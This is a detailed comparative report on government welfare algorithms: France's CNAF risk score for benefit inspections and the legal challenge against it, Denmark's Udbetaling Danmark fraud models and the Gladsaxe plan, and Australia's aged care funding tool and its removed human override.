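An inspector sees a list of files in descending order of score. CNAF's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) reports that the model led to less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. But 92% of all checks were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. The model led to 166,000 of the checks that staff carried out, about 6.5%, and to 46% of the 91,000 in-person inspections. These inspections are the most intrusive checks, because an inspector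 may visit the home, read the family's papers and question the neighbours.

### Which factors raise a score

The published ratios show that the amount and type of benefit strongly affect a household's risk score. Each ratio in the table compares a household with a reference group, such as households that receive no in-work benefit.

| Factor | Ratio before pre-filled declarations | Ratio after | Sampled files with a large, lasting overpayment |
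|---|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| Minimum income above €560 a month | 1.8 | Not used | 37% |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| A guardian who manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

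CNAF gives a reason for each factor. Claimants of the in-work benefit must declare many kinds of income every three months, so they have more chances to make a mistake. A child who earns more than 55% of the minimum wage no longer counts as a dependant, and parents may forget to report a new job. Some of the effect is arithmetical, since a family that receives €150 a month can hardly accumulate as large an overpayment as one that receives €1,500.

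One new factor is harder to defend. The model multiplies the odds by 2.9 when a claimant has lowered the pre-filled income figure by more than €150 a month on average, in at least two declarations, and the unit that verifies such corrections has not dealt with them. Some of these claimants are hiding income and others are correcting an employer's mistake, but the unit's delay raises the scores of both groups.

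CNAF excluded gender and address because no benefit rule depends on them. It also excluded nationality, although some rules differ for foreigners, and left out past inspections and how often people log in or phone. The statisticians considered disability benefits but left them out of the final model because they added too little to the prediction.

The challengers argue that the remaining factors still discriminate. A 2008 French law prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds including family situation and vulnerability due to poverty. In *Mémoire en observations*, a January 2026 brief, their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, concedes that a CAF may use such facts to calculate a benefit. He calls it direct discrimination when the same facts raise the chance of an inspection, which he says happens whenever the ratio exceeds 1. CNAF replies that it cannot assess the risk in a means-tested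 benefit without looking at means. It adds that the model targets households with a low, fluctuating income more than those with none, and that random selection would lead to more inspections of those with none.

Removing a characteristic from the model does not remove its influence if other factors correlate with it. In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department compared the 5% of households with the highest scores with all claimants. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the study showed that single parents, especially single mothers, were over-represented in the top group under both the old and the new model. Couples with at least one foreign partner and households where the claimant or partner came from outside the EU were also over-represented. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination.

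The over-representation could reflect a real difference in errors. The random sample shows that some poorer groups have more overpayments, probably because the rules that apply to them are complicated. The law allows a difference in treatment if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, so the dispute is largely about whether CNAF could reduce overpayments with less effect on these groups.

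### Versions and first use

CNAF has scored claimants since 2010, according to an amendment that deputies tabled in the Assemblée nationale. On 25 March 2010, the CNIL authorised CNAF to process personal data so that it could target inspections better. This authorisation is the closest the scoring has come to prior scrutiny, but it does not show that the CNIL examined the score's factors and their weights.

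| Version | Period of use | What outsiders could read by the end of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | From 2010 | Factors and ratios |
| 2014 | From about 2014 | Factors and ratios |
| 2018 | Late 2019 to the end of 2025 | A technical manual, but not the code |
| 2025 | Since January 2026 | Code, factors and ratios |

The challengers' list of evidence includes no similar approval for the later versions. For the current version, CNAF reports an entry in its own data-processing register, a GDPR compliance study and an impact assessment. None of these required an outside body to approve the model, and no legal text gives the scoring an end date.

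CNAF was slow to update its risk-scoring model after the law changed, although an agency that controls its own software can in theory do so immediately. It built the 2018 version on files from October 2015 to March 2017 and used it for six years, even though the government reformed the in-work benefit in 2019 and housing aid in 2021. CNAF replaced the model only when pre-filled declarations arrived.

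### How outsiders learned what the model contained

A 2016 law already required French agencies to tell people when an algorithm had contributed to an individual decision about them. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written question to the health minister, the deputy Forteza asked how CNAF was applying this rule. From such a notice, a claimant would learn that a score existed but not why it was high.

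CNAF issued a press release about its data mining in January 2022. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, took its request for the code to the CADA, the authority that advises on access to government documents. After the CADA gave its opinion in December 2022, CNAF released parts of older versions of the code. The group could then calculate how a change in a family's circumstances affected its score.

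The group published its analysis on 27 November 2023. *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question by another deputy, Couturier, describes the calculation the group uncovered. The program gave each factor a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added the coefficients and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 0.89 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4, so the strongest factors in the older code had roughly as much effect as those in the current model. Couturier also asked the government what it would do to compensate the claimants concerned. A week after the analysis, Lighthouse Reports, a journalism group that also investigated the Dutch successors to SyRI, published the method of its own investigation with French journalists.

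Disclosure was slow and partial. Campaigners could examine versions that CNAF had retired, while the 2018 version continued to select people for inspection. They asked again for the 2018 version's code on 28 January 2026, after CNAF had replaced it, and had received no answer when their lawyer filed his brief two days later.

### The agency's reforms of 2025 and 2026

CNAF set up an ethics committee on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence, which first met in March 2025. Its members include lawyers, data scientists, representatives of claimants, members of CNAF's board and staff. A new charter commits CNAF to transparency, respect for privacy and innovation that serves people. The committee discussed each stage of building the new model, and CNAF publishes its minutes.

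CNAF was more candid in its published minutes of the 4 November 2025 meeting than in the press kit. According to the minutes, participants heard of "a real risk" that judges would treat the score as an automated decision even though a person intervenes. They also heard that the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, had urged states since 2017 to abandon targeting models, and that a debate about random checks would be difficult to avoid.

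The committee does not meet the test for prior scrutiny by an outside body, because it can only advise and CNAF decides. But some of the challengers sit on it, and they obtained the October 2025 study because CNAF had sent it to the committee. CNAF expressed surprise when they produced the study in court.

On 15 January 2026 CNAF put the code of the new model online for the first time, in four programs, along with the list of factors and an explanation of how they combine. Anyone with the necessary skills can now calculate the score of an imaginary family. This is more than the Dutch government ever disclosed about SyRI, or the French tax administration about its models. Five days later, in a defence filed in court, CNAF still argued that the code of the version in use should stay secret, and did not mention the publication.

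CNAF has also promised to monitor whether particular groups are over-represented among the people inspected under the new model, with separate figures for family situation, gender, nationality, place of residence, income, age, disability, students and the self-employed. It will also compare the model's results with those of a random draw and a list of the households with the highest benefits. If 18% of random files contain a large, lasting overpayment, 166,000 random inspections would find about 30,000 of them, so the model has to do better than that to justify the scoring. The share of such errors may since have fallen, because pre-filled declarations prevent errors without anyone being scored. In April CNAF (2026) reported that claimants accept 96% of these declarations without asking for a change.

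The reforms do not reduce the model's role. CNAF expects pre-filled declarations to make many checks unnecessary and plans to move part of the freed staff to inspections based on the scores. It has lengthened the minimum interval between such inspections of the same household from 12 or 18 months to 24, which will spread them over more people.

### Does the score decide, or the inspector?

CNAF's main defence is that the score only helps to select files and that a person decides whether to open an inspection. Inspectors see the ranking but not the scores, and may choose a file lower down because they have other information or the address fits their route. An inspection changes a claimant's benefit only if the inspector finds an error. On this view, Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, does not apply.

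CNAF supported this with a table of how many households it had left alone in the 12 months after their score. In his reply of December 2025, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en réplique*, turned the same figures round:

| Score | Households inspected within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF points out that 37% of households in the highest band were not inspected, and argues that this shows officials exercise judgement. The challengers answer that the table behind this figure mixes different kinds of check and different CAFs, each with its own threshold, which hides part of the score's effect. Some of the 37% may also have been inspected too recently to be inspected again. According to the ethics committee's minutes, inspectors check almost everyone in the top 1% of scores.

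The challengers also argue that if the score hardly affects who is inspected, CNAF does not need to process the data of 32 million people to calculate it. If the score does affect who is inspected, they argue, it is itself a decision, as a credit score was in SCHUFA. Unlike a refused loan, however, an inspection is not final.

People may also behave differently when they know why they were given a file. Vincent Dubois, a sociologist who studied CAF inspections for CNAF, found that inspectors tended to treat selection by the model as a presumption of fraud and to conduct their inquiries accordingly. Yet only 7% of the inspections that the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

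### What the Conseil d'État has been asked to decide

Because CNAF had published no order to challenge, the opponents first asked its director to repeal the decision to score claimants. He did not reply, and under French procedure his silence became an implicit refusal on 16 September 2024. On 15 October, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International (2024) and ANAS, a social workers' association, asked the Conseil d'État to annul that refusal (case 498440). In their claim, they described the original decision as "revealed in various documents and communications".

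The challengers want the judges to order the repeal of the scoring on the following grounds, the later ones only if the earlier ones fail:

1. The scoring is disproportionate to the aim of reducing overpayments, breaches Article 22 of the GDPR and discriminates indirectly against protected groups.
2. It discriminates directly, through factors such as family situation and poverty.
3. It has no legal basis.
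4. The new model made the scoring unlawful, so the judges should end it from 1 January 2026.

The lack of a legal basis ended Robodebt, but it ranks near the bottom of the French challengers' arguments. They want to end the scoring, and a victory on this ground alone might let the government restore it with a decree. The legal basis could still matter if they win on Article 22, because CNAF would then need a law that permits the automated decision and protects the people concerned. France has a general provision on automated decisions by public bodies, but the challengers argue that it does not cover the score.

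The outcome may depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2008 law, the party bringing a case presents facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then show an objective justification. CNAF maintains that this rule applies only when an identified victim brings the case. The challengers cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that let associations rely on the rule without an identified victim. If the judges agree with CNAF, the challengers would have to prove that a version of the model whose code they have not seen discriminates.

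The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that deals with discrimination and complaints about public services, sent its observations on 3 October 2025. It accepted that using public money properly and fighting fraud are legitimate aims. But it concluded that CNAF had not provided enough information to show that inspecting some protected groups more often was necessary, and had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination. It also rejected the claim that inspections do not significantly affect people. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says the authority "confirmed" serious discrimination, which goes further than the quoted conclusions. Those conclusions concern CNAF's failure to justify its practice, and would carry less weight if the judges put the burden of proof on the challengers.

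Ten more organisations joined in support, including trade unions and European digital rights groups. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose answer would bind courts in every member state. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the challengers expected a hearing in the spring. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December, more than two years after the claim. CNAF has continued to score households.

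Some of the same agency's inspections do have a statutory basis. On 12 November La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a second case, about the several thousand CAF inspections that the police request each year. The social security code lets judicial authorities pass on any sign of fraud and lets benefit agencies exchange "all useful information and documents" to detect it. The group objects that the police need only suspect someone and do not have to give a reason. It is contesting these provisions and the protocols meant to regulate the exchanges, which in its view set no limits.

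## Denmark's welfare fraud unit and the Gladsaxe plan

Denmark's national benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark ("Pay Out Denmark"), uses statistical models to choose which claimants to check, as the French family benefit funds do. Unlike CNAF, it has an Act of parliament that lets it combine data about claimants for this purpose. The municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, wanted a model to find young children who might need help from social services. The model required a change in the law, which Gladsaxe never got.

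### The Acts of 2012 and 2015

Parliament set up Udbetaling Danmark in 2012 to take over pensions, child benefits, housing benefits and other payments, many of them from the municipalities. In 2021 it paid out DKK 241 billion (about €32 billion) to 2.4 million people, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024). ATP, a large pension institution, supplies all its staff and computer systems under an agreement that the government exempted from the usual procurement rules.

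DK Nyt's *Lov om Udbetaling Danmark vedtaget* reports that the Act founding Udbetaling Danmark passed by 96 votes to 8. Critics worried about older people losing in-person contact with caseworkers and about the effect on work against fraud. Finn Sørensen, who spoke against the bill, accused the government of neglecting citizens' legal protection because an amendment obliged Copenhagen to hand over sensitive data that identified individuals.

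The Act already allowed register matching, the checking of several official databases against one another. In February 2015 Manu Sareen, the minister for social affairs, introduced a bill in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, to widen this power (*Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om Udbetaling Danmark*, 2015). Readers can see what changed from the bill and the texts in Retsinformation, the official database of legislation.

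| | Act of 2012 | After the 2015 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Danish authorities and unemployment funds | Also foreign authorities, and postal companies for addresses |
| Purpose | Control of its own benefits | Control of a single case or "general control" of applicants and recipients |
| Benefits | Those it pays itself | Also benefits that municipalities pay, such as social assistance and sickness benefit |
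| Consent | Not mentioned in the matching clause | Not required from the claimant or employer |

The words "general control" matter most for statistical models because they allow the authority to process everyone's data without first suspecting anyone. Comparing one claimant with all the others requires this.

The ministry told members that part of the bill did not extend existing powers. Municipalities could already match registers for their own benefits, and could use sensitive data to do so, according to Folketinget's *Hjemmelsoversigt i kontrolsager*, a summary of the rules that the ministry called very simplified. Under the bill, Udbetaling Danmark would do this matching in their place, using only non-sensitive data. The ministry described the legal powers fairly, but one authority with data on the whole country can build models that a small municipality could not.

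The bill became law quickly, nine weeks after Sareen introduced it. The amending Act is dated 29 April 2015, according to a later bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om Udbetaling Danmark* (2016). The social affairs committee asked questions, held a technical briefing on 11 March and received the authority's own account of its matching criteria, as Folketinget's *L 148 endeligt svar på spørgsmål 4* (2015) records. One provision also became tighter between an early draft and the final Act. The draft let the authority match its results with postal service data "when necessary", while the adopted text covers only address data, and only where they help to show whether a recipient lives in Denmark or is single.

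So the committee saw more of the system than the Dutch parliament saw of SyRI, but it could not examine the models that came later. One of them was trained on fraud cases dated 2016, so it cannot have existed when the Danish parliament voted. Members also did not know how the authority would work with the municipalities. In Folketinget's *L 148 endeligt svar på spørgsmål 2*, the minister explained that Udbetaling Danmark and the municipalities' association, KL, could sign an agreement only once the law was in force. He expected the authority to base its lists on the municipalities' experience and to keep adjusting them according to how the cases turned out.

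### What the Act leaves to the authority

The matching provisions name the data sources, limit matching to non-sensitive data and state the purpose. They let the authority choose its models and variables, decide how accurate a model must be and judge what to publish. According to Amnesty, the law does not define the "unusual" living arrangements that some of the models are meant to detect.

The limit to non-sensitive data rules out less than it seems to. The Danish employment agency, which answered Amnesty for the ministry, stressed this limit. But Amnesty lists regional health data among the registers that the authority combines, and neither side explains how this fits the limit. The authority also treats citizenship as non-sensitive because it is an objective link between a person and a country, while Amnesty replies that it can reveal a person's ethnic origin. Income, household size and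 the number of rooms in a home are more clearly permitted, but they can still point to people from particular backgrounds.

The power has not lapsed. A government bill from the 2024–25 session, Folketinget (2024), proposed deleting one subsection of section 12a, the provision on municipal benefits, so the rest was still in force nine years after the amendment. The authority's board reports to the ministry on data protection every year, but this does not set an end date for the power.

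No one outside ATP closely supervises the models. The Ministry of Employment told Amnesty that it has no power to give Udbetaling Danmark instructions. The board is responsible for seeing that ATP does its job, but ATP writes its own guidelines on data security and ethics, and officials said in an interview that the board "can't really do much about that". The employment agency considers the oversight adequate because the board and parliament can ask for information at any time. It also cited an audit that found no breach of the law.

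### How the models flag a case

Udbetaling Danmark established a Joint Data Unit, which combines the registers and builds the models, partly with a private company, NNIT. The unit puts the cases with the highest risk on an *undringsliste*, a list of things to wonder about. By 2019 the authority reportedly had about 60 models. Amnesty obtained documents on four, with many of the details blacked out:

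- "Really single" looks for people who claim a single person's child allowance or pension supplement but may have a partner. Its inputs include income, marital status, past partners, and the size of the home.
- "Model abroad" estimates how strongly a person is tied to other countries, in order to find pensioners who have moved away without telling the authority. Its inputs include citizenship, entries and exits, property and bank accounts.
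- "Fictitious employment" looks for maternity benefit claims based on sham jobs. It considers, among other things, whether the person's pay rose just before the qualifying period and whether the family owns the company.
- "Unusual sickness absence" groups similar patterns of sick leave and picks out those that do not fit.

Unlike some of the other models, "Really single" has no examples of fraud to learn from. The software repeatedly splits the claimants by features such as income and floor space, and a person who ends up alone after only a few splits counts as an outlier. This identifies a household as rare, and an official must then find out whether anything is wrong with it.

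"Fictitious employment" does learn from past fraud, but from only 25 to 30 known cases. It uses naive Bayes, which compares how common each characteristic is among fraud cases and among ordinary claims. As an invented example, suppose that 6 of 30 fraud cases involved a family company, compared with 2% of ordinary claims. That characteristic would multiply the odds of fraud by ten. With four such cases instead of six, the factor would be below seven, which shows how much can depend on two cases from a single year.

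### What investigators do with the list

The authority's control team reviews the flagged cases and decides which to open. It passes others to the municipalities, whose control units investigate matters such as where a person lives. The team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, of which about 1,800 come from the models. An official told Amnesty that he would like more cases to come from the models, but the law requires the team to deal with reports from neighbours and other authorities.

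In Copenhagen, the person receives a letter saying that a "register coordination" has selected them and that the city is checking their address. They can send in a lease, proof of rent or a bank statement, and may have to attend an interview. The template does not mention an algorithm or the facts that led to the selection, and the law on public administration does not require it to. A city official said that people often phone to ask what "register coordination" means.

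Municipal control units can look beyond the registers and obtain medical records from health professionals and financial information from employers and banks. The authority confirmed that its staff may look at public social media profiles in individual cases. A 2019 journalistic investigation found that all but three municipal control teams used social media. In Vejen, officials concluded from one woman's Facebook posts that she lived with her boyfriend, and told her to repay DKK 12,500. The National Appeals Board overturned the decision because the couple's relationship did not resemble a marriage.

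Officials decide such cases under a loose rule. Under the authority's guidelines, two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship, and there are "no fixed boundaries". An official from the Dane Age Association, which represents older people, described pensioners who had to explain how often they ate with a friend. They could show their electricity or water bills but could hardly prove that they were single.

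### What Amnesty could and could not test

Between May 2022 and April 2024, Amnesty's researchers interviewed officials, academics, journalists and benefit recipients, held focus groups with people with disabilities, and sent information requests to the authority, the ministry, the data protection authority and four municipalities. They had trouble finding people willing to talk about being investigated by Udbetaling Danmark, which they attributed to fear of reprisals. Much of the personal testimony therefore concerns ordinary checks by municipalities, and is better evidence of the climate in which the models operate than of whom they select.

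The evidence on the variables is stronger because it comes from the authority's own documents. Amnesty objects mainly to "Model abroad". According to the documents, the data unit agreed with the control team to focus on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Amnesty calls this direct discrimination on grounds of nationality and ethnicity. The authority answers that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad. It flags people only if their ties to Denmark are weak or absent and their ties to another country are at least medium, and citizenship alone never counts as more than a weak tie.

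If this is correct, the model should not flag a foreign pensioner with a settled life in Denmark, and it looks less crude than Amnesty suggests. But it can still flag a foreign citizen with thin Danish records when it would not flag a Danish citizen with the same records. An official said the model uses citizenship because foreign pensioners have more incentive to move back to their families. Whether that justifies the variable depends on how much it improves the results, and the authority has not published a comparison with and without it.

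The dispute over "Really single" is about unusual homes. An official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which most people would find worth checking. But ordinary family life also differs between groups. Amnesty cites research showing that 3% of older people from the Danish majority live in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. The documents also show that the income variable is used to find people who seem to earn too little to manage alone. That is a reasonable clue to a hidden partner, but poor single parents also fit the description.

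Amnesty could not measure the effect on any of these groups. The authority refused access to code and data, saying that fraudsters might learn how to avoid the checks. It also said that it held no demographic data and constantly overwrites the list of high-risk cases. It had used accuracy measures while developing the models but had not documented them. Overwriting the list is probably good for privacy, but it makes errors very difficult to correct. If the authority discovered that a variable had been wrong for years, it would struggle to find everyone who had been listed because of it.

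Officials did say that they try to keep the true positive rate, the share of real fraud and error that a model catches, roughly equal across groups. It is hard to see how they do so without demographic data, and the measure also leaves out people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have 20 wrongful claims, and the model catches 10 in each group. The true positive rate is 50% in both, but the model could still flag 20 innocent people in the first group and 100 in the second.

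### Flagged cases and confirmed errors

Before publication, the authority gave Amnesty figures for 2023 on the three kinds of check for which it uses its own control team.

| Check | Cases the team requested | Cases it opened | Benefit stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Really single" | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| "Model abroad" | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Parental leave, including "Fictitious employment" | 491 | 207 | 72 |

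In all, the team opened 850 of 1,414 cases, and 243 ended with a lower benefit or none. Amnesty concludes that more than half of the investigations prompted by "Really single", and almost 90% of those prompted by "Model abroad", led to nothing. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the authority warned that a case opened in one year may close in the next. Still, a delay of a few months could hardly explain such a wide gap for "Model abroad".

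The last column includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the authority did not give Amnesty a separate figure for proven deception. The authority judges its models by the second column, the share of cases that its own staff think worth opening, so a model can score well by raising plausible suspicions whether or not they turn out to be true.

A more useful test would compare the models with random checks, as CNAF has promised to do in France, or with tips from the public. Even a success rate of 17% could be a good result if random checks found errors in 2% of cases. Without such a comparison, it is hard to assess either Amnesty's view that the models are ineffective or the authority's view that they are proportionate.

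Copenhagen opened 22 residence cases from register searches in 2022 and 80 in 2023, while other public authorities supplied more than 320 in each year. An official in the city's control unit told Amnesty that "more often than not there is no fraud" in the cases from Udbetaling Danmark. The official thought that people without casework experience had built the models, although the city had given its views in meetings. In 2015 the minister had told parliament that the lists would be based on municipal experience.

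The authority rejects Amnesty's main conclusions. It says it makes no automated decisions against citizens, since a caseworker must review every case, and that its use of data has a legal basis. It also denies that its models amount to social scoring, which the EU's AI Act bans. Amnesty accepts that caseworkers review the cases, but considers the selection itself a violation of claimants' rights.

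An independent regulator could settle some of this by examining the models. The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, told Amnesty that the organisation processing the data is responsible for safeguards, and that it intervenes when it receives complaints or enquiries. But people rarely complain about a model they have never heard of. Amnesty points out that Article 58 of the GDPR lets the regulator order organisations to provide information, so it need not wait for either. Datatilsynet set up an internal project group on artificial intelligence after the Danish Institute for Human Rights reported on algorithms in casework, according to its *Nyhedsbrev 12.05.22* (2022).

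### Gladsaxe asks for an exemption

Gladsaxe has about 70,000 inhabitants. In *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede*, Kristensen (2022) reconstructed what happened there from municipal files and 13 interviews with politicians, directors and staff. He acknowledges that these insiders may have judged their own actions kindly.

The idea came from a review of old cases in 2016. It showed that the municipality often recognised that a child was in difficulty only at the age of 8 to 12, although separate departments had noticed signs much earlier. Staff wanted to combine what the departments knew about every child up to the age of six. They chose 44 possible indicators, such as support from the educational psychology service. They planned to train a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, on data about children already known to be vulnerable and all other children. A professional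 would look at each result and could discard it. Otherwise the municipality would ask the parents for consent to go further, and delete the case if they refused.

Danish law did not allow the municipality to combine the data in this way. Gladsaxe had the status of a "free municipality", which could apply for exemptions from national rules, and the council approved an application in September 2017 by 24 votes to 1. What followed was a series of attempts to find a legal basis:

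- In December 2017 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Interior refused the exemption, but said that it would try to meet the request through a general provision in the new data protection bill.
- On 1 March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe as an inspiration in its plan for what it called ghettos. National newspapers and social media erupted, with comparisons to East Germany, China and Orwell's *1984*.
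- In May parliament passed the data protection Act, which did not provide the legal basis after all.
- In June a new bill and support from the minister for children, Mai Mercado, revived the municipality's hopes, and ministry staff visited in August.
- On 3 December thieves took four computers from the town hall. One held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 personal identity numbers.
- On 14 December Christina Egelund of Liberal Alliance, one of the governing parties, withdrew her support, and the plan no longer had a majority in parliament.
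- In January 2019 the municipality suspended the project.

Some accounts of the plan are inaccurate. Newspapers described it as a points system for families, but Kristensen says it never was one. Amnesty writes that the municipality piloted a model with more than 200 indicators in 2018, but according to the municipal files, the model had 44 indicators and was never finished or used. The data protection authority's role is also easy to exaggerate. Kristensen mentions it only as the body to which Gladsaxe reported the stolen data, and the theft had no direct connection with the model.

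Local politicians had approved the application without fully understanding the method, and several told Kristensen that they could not defend it when the criticism began. One councillor feared that parents would turn away the health visitor if they thought she was collecting data for a risk category. The municipality had not consulted families, because it considered the model too unfinished to show them.

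### Why one plan stopped and the other continued

Gladsaxe had to ask for permission several times and could have been refused each time. Its application also described the plan before the municipality had processed every child's data, so journalists could criticise the plan before it was fully carried out. Staff kept working on the model for months after the public outcry of March 2018, so the outcry alone did not stop the project. But the municipality still needed a majority in parliament, and the outcry was one reason it did not get one.

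Udbetaling Danmark had obtained its powers three years earlier. It can add a model or a variable without returning to parliament, so when Amnesty criticised it in 2024, no decision depended on a vote. The authority could truthfully reply that its work had a legal basis, and decline to release the data needed to test the models. Opponents could still ask a court to assess the Act under the European Convention on Human Rights, as the claimants did with SyRI, but they would have to bring and pay for the case themselves.

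The comparison is limited because a plan to score every small child was always likely to cause more alarm than checks on people who receive public money, and it might have failed even if Gladsaxe had already had the necessary powers. Stopping the plan may also have had a drawback. The municipality's former chief executive spoke of a "double ethics", meaning that both using data and leaving them unused can be wrong. Gladsaxe continued to help families through ordinary visits and support, but it never found out whether the model would have identified children whom its staff had missed.

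## Australia's aged care assessment tool

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024 gives officials much less discretion than their counterparts at Denmark's benefits authority, who receive a list of flagged cases and decide which to open. The Act requires officials to follow a prescribed method when they decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person, and since 1 November 2025 a computer program has applied that method. The assessor who interviews the person cannot change the result. Unlike Robodebt, which lacked a law it needed, the aged care program has a law, but that law removed a safeguard, the human override that the government had told assessors they would have.

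### How the tool sets a budget

The programme, called Support at Home, has eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A neighbouring level can mean between A$5,300 and A$20,000 more or less each year. Applicants go through the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital questionnaire:

1. A trained assessor visits or phones the person. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, and a complex one can last three hours.
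2. The assessor enters answers about mobility, memory, daily living and personal circumstances, and adds the results of up to 11 standard clinical tests where they are relevant.
3. One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level. A separate algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.
4. The assessor writes a support plan to fit the level.
5. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, checks the assessment and issues the approval.

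The funding algorithm has three layers. The first groups people by what they can do for themselves, and the second accounts for how well their present arrangements meet their needs. Two women who cannot shower unaided would start in the same group, but the second layer could separate them if a daughter already helps one of them every morning. The third layer adds "compounding factors" that make a person's care more complex than that of others in the same position.

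Assessors can also type notes into free text fields. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm does not use these notes, although they help the assessor write the support plan. A fact that fits none of the set answers therefore cannot affect the funding.

The government insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence because it applies fixed rules. That fairly describes the first two layers, but the third consists of regression equations, whose weights come from data rather than from legislators. France's CNAF uses a related statistical method to score families.

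### From the Act to the equations

Internal emails and guidance that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show how each legal text depends on the one above it.

| Text | What it settles | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 65 of the Act | Approval of a person for funded services | Parliament |
| Section 78 of the Act | The person's funding level, which must follow criteria, methods or procedures in the rules | Parliament |
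| Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 | The criteria for each level, including the first two layers of the algorithm | Government, by delegated legislation |
| Regression equations | The third layer | Department |
| Assessment manual | When an assessor may override a result | Department |

The Act gives these powers to the System Governor, who is the secretary of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. According to the department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), assessment delegates act in that role. A person therefore formally makes every decision, but the decisions still count as automated because the delegate adds little to the result.

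When Parliament passed the Act in November 2024, it created a duty to follow a method that the government had not yet written into law. Delegated legislation in Australia normally goes before both houses, and either can reject it, but a senator who read the Rules would have found only the first two layers, not the equations. The department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after it began using the algorithm to determine people's funding.

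Before the launch, an official wrote in an email of 19 October 2025 about a Robodebt Royal Commission recommendation that independent experts could examine the algorithm, "as it is not a black box model", and that the Rules did not contain the equations. The department could have disclosed the algorithm's workings to outsiders a year earlier than it did.

If section 78 requires officials to use criteria, methods or procedures that the Rules prescribe, a challenger might argue that equations outside the Rules cannot lawfully change anyone's funding. The outcome would depend on how a court read section 81-10.

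The chain also has no effective expiry clause. Delegated legislation in Australia normally lapses after about ten years, but the government can remake the same rules, and the duty in section 78 would continue anyway.

### How assessors lost the override

When the department trialled early versions of the tool, assessors could override the result. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that the department's May 2025 guide for assessors still allowed them to accept or adjust it. Officials later told the Senate hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, released in May 2024, to remove the override. If that is right, the guide still included the power a year after the government had decided to remove it.

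Providers and assessors learned of the change only a few days before 1 November, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. The emails are consistent with this account. Officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October, and the department planned to release the revised manual on 31 October, the day before the Act took effect.

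Under the new manual, assessors can depart from the result only to recommend a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They may not change a person's level of ongoing home support. In its prepared answers, the department ruled out an exception for First Nations people, though assessors could use culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

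The override button remained in the software, so an assessor could still correct a level she thought was wrong, although according to the department's legal advice she had no power to do so. Assessors who used the button had to give a reason, and the department said it would monitor its use and discuss any misuse with assessors' employers.

The department attributed this limit to section 81-10, which it described as prescriptive. Section 78 appears broad enough to allow a different rule, such as one letting a delegate choose another level if they gave clinical reasons in writing. The Act required officials to follow the Rules, and the government then wrote Rules that left them no discretion. A member of parliament who read only section 78 could not have known that officials would have none.

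At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, answered that they checked that the assessor had completed the tool properly. She said the delegate decides whether the answers accurately represent the person, and the funding level follows from those answers. This check matters because a wrong answer can cost someone thousands of dollars a year, but it does not help a person whose needs the algorithm underestimates even when all the answers are correct.

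### Testing before launch

Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial in which assessors interviewed actors who played older people. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 real assessments in three months. The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data.

Taylor Fry's report, which the department released with the emails, is the closest the tool came to prior scrutiny. The consultants considered whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not review the model the department was building from the data. They assumed that a classification system would at first run alongside funding decisions, and advised that it was prudent to run such systems for a time before funding depended on them. They wrote that it was outside their scope to consider whether the system could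 replace a human decision-maker, and urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

Fewer than 3% of the trial's 22,000 participants took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. That is at most 660 people for each test, or about 80 for each funding level if they were spread evenly. Few people took the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. Any weights based on these tests would rest on data from far fewer than 22,000 people.

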